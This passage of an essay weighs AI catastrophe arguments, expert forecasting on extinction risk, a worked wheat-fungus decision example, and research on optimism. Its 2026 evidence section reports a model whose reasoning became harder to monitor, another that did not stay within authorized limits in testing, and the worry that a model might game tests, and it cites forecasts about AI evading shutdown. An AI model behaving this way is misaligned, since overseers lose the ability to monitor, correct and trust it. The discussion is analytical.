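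People who want to help make AI safe face what Nielsen calls the alignment dilemma. Progress is easiest when they work on real systems, but methods such as RLHF also make AI more pleasant to use and more profitable, which speeds up its development. In 2023 Nielsen said he was torn about whether people should do this work. He had attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and declined any further involvement.

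Nielsen also dislikes being asked for his "probability of doom", because the answer depends on what people choose to do. He has heard staff at AI companies talk about the number as if their own choices couldn't change it. His complaint about how people use the figure is fair, but it doesn't apply to someone who gives separate probabilities for separate choices, as Yudkowsky and Soares in effect do.

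### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen begins his case for worrying with a question for an imagined oracle that knows everything: is there a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare build a device that destroys the world, without arousing suspicion? He calls this a recipe for ruin. Whether one exists depends on the laws of nature and on what people can already make, not on how clever AI is.

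Destruction on this scale takes a lot of energy, but whatever sets it off doesn't have to supply that energy if it starts a process that spreads by itself. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a crystal called ice-nine turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine at room temperature. One crystal dropped into the sea would freeze all the oceans.

Ice-nine is fictional, and some people argue that it must be impossible because the molecules in the oceans have been colliding for billions of years and would have formed it by now. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring. It shows that ice-nine is unlikely to form by chance in the next thousand years. But even an arrangement of molecules that isn't very complicated can be too unlikely to have ever formed by accident, and a designer could still make it on purpose.

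Something a little similar happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life around them. Fire, another near miss, spreads by itself and can burn an area the size of a country. Nielsen thinks it might have been a recipe for ruin if the air contained much more oxygen.

None of this shows that a cheap recipe exists. Nielsen calls the discovery of one "very likely" if people develop superintelligent AI, but he admits that this rests largely on intuition and that people with other training have different intuitions. The programmer John Carmack, whom he considers thoughtful and honest, refused even to consider the question. Nobody has found a recipe for ruin, but this is weak evidence against one, because people would probably have missed it. Critics could still fairly object that "very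 likely" is a strong claim to base largely on intuition.

He lists four hopes: that no such recipes exist, that a superintelligence can't find them, that its safeguards will keep people from learning them, and that nobody who learns one will be willing and able to use it. He has strong doubts about all four, but only one has to hold. If the hopes were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance that all four would fail would be about 6%. If each had only a 20% chance, it would be about 41%. But they are not independent, since a world with many cheap recipes would make all four less likely to hold.

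Nielsen gives the second hope some support by pointing out that intelligence can't replace experiments where the facts depend on history. Nobody, however fast they thought, could work out from physics alone that human bodies use DNA. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build an enormous machine. Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to make the fastest progress where people already have accurate theories, as in much of physics and chemistry, but he also expects some of the recipes to be found there.

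### Why the danger is hard to argue for

Sceptics often ask, reasonably, for a detailed account of how AI would kill everyone. Nielsen notes that when Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wanted to warn President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they brought him detailed claims about which materials would split and how a chain reaction would release so much energy. But Nielsen gives three reasons why nobody can give a similarly detailed account for superintelligent AI.

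A detailed account would be dangerous. For example, the most convincing way to prove that anyone could build an antimatter bomb cheaply would be to publish working instructions. Nielsen thinks people should be glad that the warnings are vague, although he understands why the vagueness annoys critics of the warnings. He followed his own advice in 2026, when he removed a passage about specific viruses from the published version of his talk.

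A strong enough argument that a disaster is coming would also tend to lead people to prevent it, as the warnings about CFCs helped to do, so stronger arguments are less likely to be confirmed by events.

If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have the same problem when they write characters much cleverer than themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories and tricks someone into mixing the resulting proteins, which assemble themselves into microscopic machines. Critics can attack each step, but he says he means the example only as a lower limit and that a superintelligence would think of something better.

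These three reasons help explain why the debate makes little progress. Nielsen observes that few people change their minds about the big question, and that those who do mostly follow their friends. He used to blame the quality of the arguments, but he came to think that the subject is extremely hard, like the foundations of quantum mechanics.

The three reasons are not evidence that the danger is real, though, and Nielsen himself says they would hold even if the worries were "total baloney". If we would expect vague warnings whether or not AI is dangerous, they can't help us decide whether it is. Someone who took the three reasons as evidence could defend any imaginary danger in the same way. The pessimist needs other evidence, such as how present systems behave.

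### Evidence from 2026

Some recent results support Christiano's view. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems that carry out research themselves had mitigated all ten alignment failures the team chose as targets. This looks like an early example of what Christiano predicted in 2022, that AI would help with alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. The result also counts against the idea that more effort would produce only noise.

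But people had already identified those ten failures, and mitigating a failure doesn't always remove it. Premise 4 concerns faults that nobody notices until an AI is dangerous, and success with known faults is weaker evidence about unnoticed ones.

Other evidence supports the pessimists. Current AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, had become harder to monitor. This check is imperfect because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, but it is one of the few ways to look beyond behaviour. If it stops working as models improve, premise 2 becomes more worrying.

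Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This can support either side. After years of work on alignment, a leading company still couldn't get its newest model to stay reliably within its limits. But OpenAI found the fault in testing and held the model back, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect a normal technology to develop. The episode doesn't show whether tests would catch a model that was trying to pass them.

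Premise 1, that nobody can stop the race, also looks less certain than it did. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve themselves. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of its rival OpenAI promised to match it.

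Letting evaluators in is much easier than slowing down, and neither company promised to stop. Yudkowsky had also argued that restraint by the leading companies only postpones the disaster, because others catch up. His usual example of a company that would keep going anyway was Facebook, now Meta. A few days after Amodei's essay, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. A delay could still be valuable if researchers learn something during it, as in the earlier example of a government waiting for tests.

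### How forecasters differ

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried to find out whether people would agree about such risks if they argued properly. Between June and October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

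The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others in their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers offered prizes for good forecasts and persuasive explanations. Because nobody could score the long-range questions until 2100, the organizers rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's answers.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Both figures are far below Yudkowsky's estimate, but they predate the release of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

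In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, but both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

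The superforecasters were not necessarily as wrong about extinction. Their 0.38% combines the chance that people build dangerously capable AI by 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone. If they had put the first chance at 50% and it is really 100%, correcting it would only double their estimate to 0.76%. The correction could raise their estimate to the experts' 3% only if they had put the first chance below about 13%. Otherwise, the rest of the gap must come from their views on what such an AI would do, and a mathematics competition provides little evidence about that.

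In a second study, in 2023, the institute looked for the source of the disagreement. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read, argue and forecast for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had changed its views much, and this wasn't because they had misunderstood each other.

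The researchers also asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. The most promising question was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But by the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. They disagreed more about their starting assumptions. The sceptics thought that an extraordinary claim needed very strong evidence and that many things would have to go wrong at once. The worried group thought it natural that a more capable kind of agent would displace a less capable one.

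The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a median estimate of 40% for a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. So much of the dispute was about timing. The sceptics expected people to have decades or centuries to notice and deal with problems, and the worried group did not.

More recent surveys haven't ended the disagreement. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the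 median superforecaster said 2047. The institute warned that, judging by recent test results, its median expert is probably substantially underestimating the pace of progress. If so, people may have less time to find a solution than most of these forecasters assumed.

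## Estimating the odds and deciding what to do

Someone who no longer relies on either "I see no solution" or "these things always turn out fine" still needs an estimate to act on. It helps to split the question into parts and look into each one separately.

Suppose plant scientists expect a new fungus to reach a country in 15 years and attack its wheat. "Will anyone solve this?" is too vague to put odds on. "Will farmers be growing resistant wheat on most of the country's wheat land by 2041?" has a deadline, and everyone will be able to see the answer. The forecaster then estimates four chances:

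1. That a solution is possible. Breeders have beaten similar diseases before (Borlaug's early work in Mexico produced wheat that resisted stem rust), and no known law of biology protects this one. Say 0.9.
2. That somebody finds it in time, if it is possible. This includes solutions nobody has thought of yet. But a new variety can take ten years to breed, which leaves little time for a false start. Say 0.4.
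3. That people use it, if somebody finds it. The seed may cost more, or yield less in years when the fungus stays away. Say 0.7.
4. That disaster follows if any of this fails. The country could import grain or grow other crops, so a failure would not always mean famine. Say 0.3.

Multiplying the first three gives a 25% chance that people find a solution and use it. That leaves a 75% chance of failure, and 30% of failures end in famine, so the risk of famine is about 22%. The table compares this with a more pessimistic and a more optimistic forecaster.

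| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution is possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Somebody finds it in time | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| People use it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All three | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Risk of famine | 28% | 22% | 12% |

The optimist thinks a solution is about eleven times as likely as the pessimist does, yet their estimates of the famine risk differ by little more than a factor of two. They agree that only 30% of failures end in famine, so neither can put the risk above 30%. This share, the fourth number, matters more here than the chance of a solution, though people can argue about human ingenuity without mentioning it. The middle forecaster's estimate of the risk would be 67% if 90% of failures led to famine, and under 4% if only 5% did.

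The middle forecaster also expects the problem to go unsolved and expects no famine. She is pessimistic about whether the problem will be solved, but not about whether there will be a famine.

Suppose the government can afford one of three measures. More research would raise the chance of finding a solution in time from 0.4 to 0.5, cutting the middle forecaster's risk from 22.4% to 20.6%. Subsidized seed would raise the chance that farmers use the solution from 0.7 to 0.9, cutting the risk to 20.3%. A grain reserve would lower the share of failures that end in famine from 30% to 20%, cutting the risk to 15%, even though it would do nothing about the fungus.

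The reserve is also the best choice on both the pessimist's numbers, where it cuts the risk by 9.5 percentage points, and the optimist's, where it cuts the risk by 4. If a famine would cost £10 billion, the reserve is worth about £950 million to the pessimist and £400 million to the optimist. They would disagree about building it only if it cost between those two amounts. Choosing the reserve doesn't depend on getting these numbers exactly right, though Deutsch would call them all prophecy.

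### When multiplying misleads

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about an even chance of surviving each stage, or about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but people could have spotted a fault in this forecast at the time. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than 50%. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, his overall chance would have been 16%.

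Adding steps also lowers the estimate, even when each step looks likely. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening. So people will tend to be gloomy if they divide the solution into ten steps and cheerful if they divide the disaster into ten steps, even if they know nothing about the problem.

Even a three-step estimate can mislead if the probabilities tend to be high or low together. A forecaster who thinks the pessimist and the optimist in the table are equally likely to be right should average their final estimates, 5% and 60%, to get a 33% chance of a solution. If she instead averages their inputs for each step, getting 0.825, 0.425 and 0.7, and multiplies these, she gets only 25%. That method assumes that a fungus that is easy to beat in the laboratory is no more likely than a difficult one to be easy to beat in the fields.

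A forecaster can guard against such mistakes by estimating how likely each step is given that all the earlier ones have happened, and by including the chance of success by some other route. She can also estimate the overall probability directly, for example from how often breeders have met similar deadlines. If that gives 60% and the multiplication gives 5%, she has made a mistake somewhere. She should also allow for the chance that the whole model is wrong, as with the safety report on the particle collider.

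### What overconfidence costs

Tetlock's experts lost points according to the squared gap between their forecast and the result. Forecasters call this the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster reports p, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

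The first term on the right, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event, and nobody can avoid it without learning more. The second term, (p − q)², is the penalty for reporting the wrong number. It is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting what she believes.

If the true chance is 70%, someone who reports 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and someone who reports 99% has an average penalty of 0.29. A person who knows nothing about the subject and says 50% does better than the second, with an average penalty of 0.25. Any report above 90% does worse than 50% here.

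The Brier score is less useful for rare disasters because it barely penalizes errors that can change a decision. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%, the error adds only about 0.0001 to his average penalty. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to wait for safety tests, waiting was better if the danger was above about 0.2%. A forecast of 0.01% would have led the government to go ahead, causing terrible harm on average.

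A forecast for 2041 also can't be scored until 2041. In the meantime, a forecaster can predict nearer events, such as whether any variety will survive a field trial by 2029. If she proves overconfident across thirty of these predictions, she should move her long-range estimates closer to 50%.

### What should change the estimate

Suppose a field trial is due next year. The forecaster thinks it has a 60% chance of going well if breeders are going to find a solution in time, and a 20% chance if they aren't. By Bayes' theorem, her 0.4 probability that somebody finds a solution in time should rise to 0.67 if the trial goes well and fall to 0.25 if it goes badly. She can't raise her estimate after a success but dismiss a failure because "trials often fail".

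For most problems, observations like these should matter:

| Question | Better news | Worse news |
|---|---|---|
| Is a solution possible? | Somebody solves a smaller version of the problem | A proof or a well-tested law rules out the goal itself |
| Will somebody find it in time? | Teams using different methods all make progress, or many more people join the search | Well-funded teams keep failing for the same reason, or the deadline moves closer |
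| Will people use it? | It gets cheap enough that users gain by adopting it | The people who would have to pay get none of the benefit |
| Will failure mean disaster? | Another country fails and copes | A backup system breaks down in a test |

Some experiences should have almost no effect on the estimate. A frightening film about famine doesn't make famine more likely, and ten articles that all rely on the same press release are worth about as much as one. It is best to write and sign the list before the news arrives, because that makes it harder to claim afterwards, as many of Tetlock's experts did, that a failed forecast was almost right.

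### Hope that goes beyond the evidence

So far the advice has been to believe what the evidence supports. The American philosopher William James, in *The Sentiment Of Rationality*, gave an example in which that seems to be bad advice. A climber in the Alps is stuck in a place he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. Confidence will steady his feet and he may succeed, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, then jump in despair and fall. James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who had claimed that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

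James's climber can see the drop clearly. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, James described a different temperament, the poet Walt Whitman's, as an optimism that makes people unable to believe that anything seriously evil can exist.

Suppose the climber has an 80% chance of surviving if he is confident and a 40% chance if he isn't. A confident climber who says 80% is right, and so is a doubtful climber who says 40%. The evidence doesn't favor either belief because each makes itself true, so he may as well adopt the one that gives him the better chance. This is the best case for James, and in it the climber's hope doesn't exceed the evidence.

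But perhaps the climber has an 80% chance of success only if he feels certain. He is then overconfident by 20 points, but he is still much better off than if he had estimated 40% and been right, because success matters more to him than an accurate estimate.

Confidence helps the climber carry out a decision, but it can also lead him to make the wrong one when he has another option. Suppose a rescue party has a 90% chance of reaching him before the cold kills him. A climber who feels certain of his leap will jump, with an 80% chance of surviving, while one who judges his chances accurately will wait for rescue.

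Most people seem to recognize that optimism is more appropriate when carrying out a decision than when making one. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, told 80 people about characters who were starting a business, having surgery, hosting a party or applying for an academic award, and gave each character's real chance of success. The participants said that somebody carrying out a decision should believe their chances were about 8 points better than they were. For somebody still deciding, they recommended a figure only 2 points above the truth, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

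In *Grit*, the philosophers Morton and Paul (2018) defend a similar kind of hope over longer periods. They think people often quit because setbacks destroy their confidence that more effort will work, rather than because they lack willpower. An earlier draft (Paul and Morton 2016) gives the examples of having a paper rejected by yet another journal and failing a physical. People who persevere respond to such setbacks in a way that preserves their confidence, which Morton and Paul call epistemic resilience. The philosophers accept that setbacks are evidence of future failure, but argue that the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable response, and that someone who has committed herself to a goal may choose one that helps her continue.

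For example, a novelist might think it equally likely that her book is good enough to publish or not, and then have it rejected by ten publishers. If publishers reject a good book 90% of the time, and always reject a bad one, her credence that the book is good enough should fall to 26%. If they reject even good books 97% of the time, it should fall only to 42%. She doesn't know which rate is right, and she may reasonably work with the second. After a hundred rejections, however, her credence should be about 5% even at the second rate, so grit gives her more time but doesn't justify ignoring publishers indefinitely.

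Morton and Paul conclude that such resilience can be rational, although many displays of it aren't. They add that it may be irrational for people living with severe scarcity or oppression. One reason might be that these people have less room for mistakes. A novelist who misjudges her chances loses some years, and she may also lose her home if she has no savings.

Marušić's *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this view makes it hard to coordinate how a person reasons before committing to a goal with how she reasons afterwards. If the novelist would have said 26% before she committed, it is odd that she may say 42% now, when the rejections are the same. One practical answer is to set a date for reconsidering, and then use the estimate she would give a friend. Climbers do something like this when they agree on a time to turn back, whether or not they have reached the summit.

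People can persist against long odds without overestimating them. If a hundred research teams each have an independent 2% chance of curing a disease, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed, so each team can have a good reason to try even though it correctly expects to fail.

James's argument also gets weaker as problems get bigger. The climber's belief affects his own legs, but one person's confidence that there will be no nuclear war doesn't affect whether anyone launches missiles. Shared belief is more powerful. Nielsen points out that many people in San Francisco have organized their lives around artificial general intelligence, which doesn't exist, and that their belief in it has attracted tens of billions of dollars and a great deal of talent. He thinks neglected ideas would advance much faster if people believed in them as strongly. But he also fears what those people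 may build, so shared belief can help bring about a bad outcome as easily as a good one.

### Does optimism improve performance?

Many studies have found that optimistic people do better. In defending techno-optimism, Danaher cites research on people who idealize their romantic partners and on patients with HIV and breast cancer. These studies can't easily show that optimism caused the better results. A couple may idealize each other because they get on well, and a patient with a milder illness has more reason to be hopeful. Other studies have found no benefit. In 2004 Penelope Schofield and colleagues reported that among 179 patients with lung cancer, the optimists lived no longer than the pessimists.

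Tenney and her colleagues tested whether optimism affects performance by randomly making some people more optimistic than others. In one experiment, 102 people practiced guessing the ages of strangers in five photographs before taking a real test, in which each correct answer earned a chance of a $50 prize. Regardless of how people did in practice, the researchers told some that they would probably get 70% right on the real test and told the others 30%. The first group became more optimistic, expecting 66% on average, against 44% in the second. Separately, the researchers described the experiment to other people and offered them prizes for predicting the two groups' scores.

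They repeated this with mathematics questions and *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search crowded drawings for a man in a striped shirt.

| Test | Score of the optimistic group | Score of the pessimistic group | Lead that others predicted for the optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 14 points |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 12 points |
| Mathematics, students in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 29 points |
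| Mathematics, online again | 38.4% | 45.0% | 15 points |
| Finding Waldo in 12 pictures | 5.6 found | 5.3 found | 2.1 more found |

None of the optimists' small leads was statistically significant. The pessimists did better in the fourth test, but this seems to be because they happened to be slightly better at mathematics, since the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

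Optimism made people more persistent. The optimists spent 15 minutes looking for Waldo, about a fifth longer than the pessimists' 12.4 minutes, but found only about 5% more Waldos, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results don't rule out a small benefit. The first mathematics test had about a hundred people in each group, and a rough calculation suggests that the optimists plausibly did anywhere from 5 points worse to 7 points better. That range excludes the 12-point advantage other people predicted, but it allows one of 3 or 4 points, which would still be worth having.

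The tests also lasted only minutes, and a person who gives up on a puzzle can't lose much. Breeding wheat or proving a theorem takes years, and someone who quits after two years finds nothing. If optimism mainly makes people keep going, it should help most where the last hour of work is as valuable as the first, but nobody has tested that by randomly assigning scientists to be more optimistic. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, says the research doesn't show that optimism is useless as a broad approach to life.

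### Does confidence breed complacency?

Too much confidence can also make people try less hard. Scientific American's *Should We Chill Out about Global Warming?* says environmentalists fear that optimism will make people complacent and weaken activism. But its writer found optimistic essays on the climate inspiring and planned to give them to students who had become gloomy. Neither the environmentalists' fear nor the writer's reaction is much evidence of how optimism affects effort.

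Some experiments support the fear. In 2002 Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues raised the confidence of 43 of 87 students playing a logic game, and those students did worse in the next round. A second study, with 104 students, suggested that confident players made more mistakes because they were too sure they had understood the clues so far.

What people are confident about seems to matter. Also in 2002, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer reported on German graduates looking for work. Those who expected to find a good job got more offers over the next two years, while those who often daydreamed about having one sent out fewer applications and got fewer offers. Perhaps daydreaming lets people enjoy success without working for it, though this was not a randomized experiment either.

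The economist Paul Romer makes a similar distinction in *Conditional Optimism*. He compares complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism to that of a child who thinks they could build a treehouse with some wood and nails and a few friends. A complacent optimist thinks success is likely whatever anyone does. A conditional optimist has a reason to act, because they think success is likely if people work for it and unlikely otherwise.

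Romer also claims that pessimism is more likely to lead to denial, apathy and anger than to action. He offers no evidence for this, and a large experiment supports it only partly. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported on 59,440 people in 63 countries who each saw one of eleven messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The gloomy one did the most to get people to share information online. But none of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. A campaigner could therefore reasonably use a gloomy message to get people to share information, but would need something else to get them to do tedious work.

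### Four attitudes to the same problem

Several writers have tried to describe an attitude that avoids both despair and complacency. Their proposals sound alike but would lead people to spend their time and money differently.

Nielsen's wise optimism starts by accepting the danger. He compares people who deny it to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. He wants people to speed up safety along with technology, which he calls "coceleration", rather than just speeding technology up or slowing it down. He would put most of the effort into kinds of safety that companies have no reason to sell. Companies did have a reason to make jet airliners safer, because when the first one, the Comet, kept crashing, customers stopped buying it and rival manufacturers built safer aircraft. Nobody responds that quickly to harms that are slow, hard to see or spread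 over everyone.

One of Nielsen's examples is DNA made to order. Companies that produce roughly 80% of it belong to a group that checks orders against a list of dangerous pathogens. Nielsen describes proposals to keep encrypted records of every order. The encryption would stop the companies from snooping on their customers, but investigators with something like a search warrant could use the records to trace the source of a new disease.

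Romer trusts markets more, provided governments change the prices. He relies on work by the economists Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff, who found that over two centuries people increased yearly extraction of natural resources a hundredfold or a thousandfold, while prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. Companies kept finding cheaper ways to extract resources even with no prospect of higher prices. Romer concludes that small incentives can produce a lot of innovation, good or bad.

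So he proposes a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and is certain to rise. Inventors would start working at once on ways to avoid it, and by the time it was high, hardly anyone would need to pay it. The plan depends on inventors believing the tax will last, but Australia abolished its carbon price two years after introducing it in 2012.

Danaher's modest techno-optimism consists of four claims: (1) it is at least possible that technology will play a key part in making good prevail over bad; (2) whether it does depends on what people do together; (3) believing that they can succeed makes success more likely; and (4) they should therefore cultivate that belief and act on it. The third claim is the weakest, because the studies he cites are about individuals, and the experiments by Tenney and her colleagues found little benefit even for them.

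But his practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. He thinks a society needs institutions to generate ideas, select the best and turn them into things people can use. Markets select what is profitable, voters select what is popular, and scientists select what other scientists can replicate, but none selects directly for what is good. So he would work on the institutions before backing any particular invention.

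Van Der Lugt defends hopeful pessimism, an idea she borrows from the philosopher John Gray, who called himself "hopefully pessimistic" on the radio. A hopeful pessimist refuses to assume that things will improve but still hopes and works for improvement. Optimists want to motivate people with success stories, whereas she thinks that facing the damage honestly moves people to act. She also cares about consolation. Telling people that their suffering serves a purpose can make it worse, and some suffering never leads to anything good. Her view therefore gives particular weight to people whom a solution would reach too late.

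If each attitude guided policy on the wheat fungus, the first steps might look like this:

| Attitude | First step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wise optimism | Pay for spore monitoring and other protection that seed companies won't sell | The monitoring gives officials too much power |
| Conditional optimism | Tax vulnerable seed lightly now and more each year | A later government repeals the tax |
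| Modest techno-optimism | Reform how the country funds, tests and distributes new varieties | Reform takes longer than 15 years |
| Hopeful pessimism | Plan how to feed people if no resistant wheat arrives | Too little money goes to finding a cure |

With 15 years left and enough money, a government could do all four. If only three years were left, a slowly rising tax would hardly have begun to work by the end, and new institutions would have only just started operating. The plan to feed people would then be the most urgent, which is consistent with the grain reserve calculation.

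The attitudes differ most when the cure itself might be dangerous. Suppose a company offers to release an engineered virus that kills the fungus but might spread to fungi that forests need. A conditional optimist could tax the company for the expected damage, to give it a reason to develop something safer. Nielsen thinks such taxes are worth trying but warns that they are hard to set when nobody can measure the harm. Even for carbon dioxide, official American estimates of the damage have ranged from under $10 a tonne to over $200, depending on who was president. Nielsen would want tests and safeguards to catch up before the release, and if no defence were possible, he might want people to stop that line of research. Danaher's approach would take the decision away from the company, because it would be choosing the virus for profit. A hopeful pessimist would ask who depends on those forests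 and what they would live on if the virus spread.
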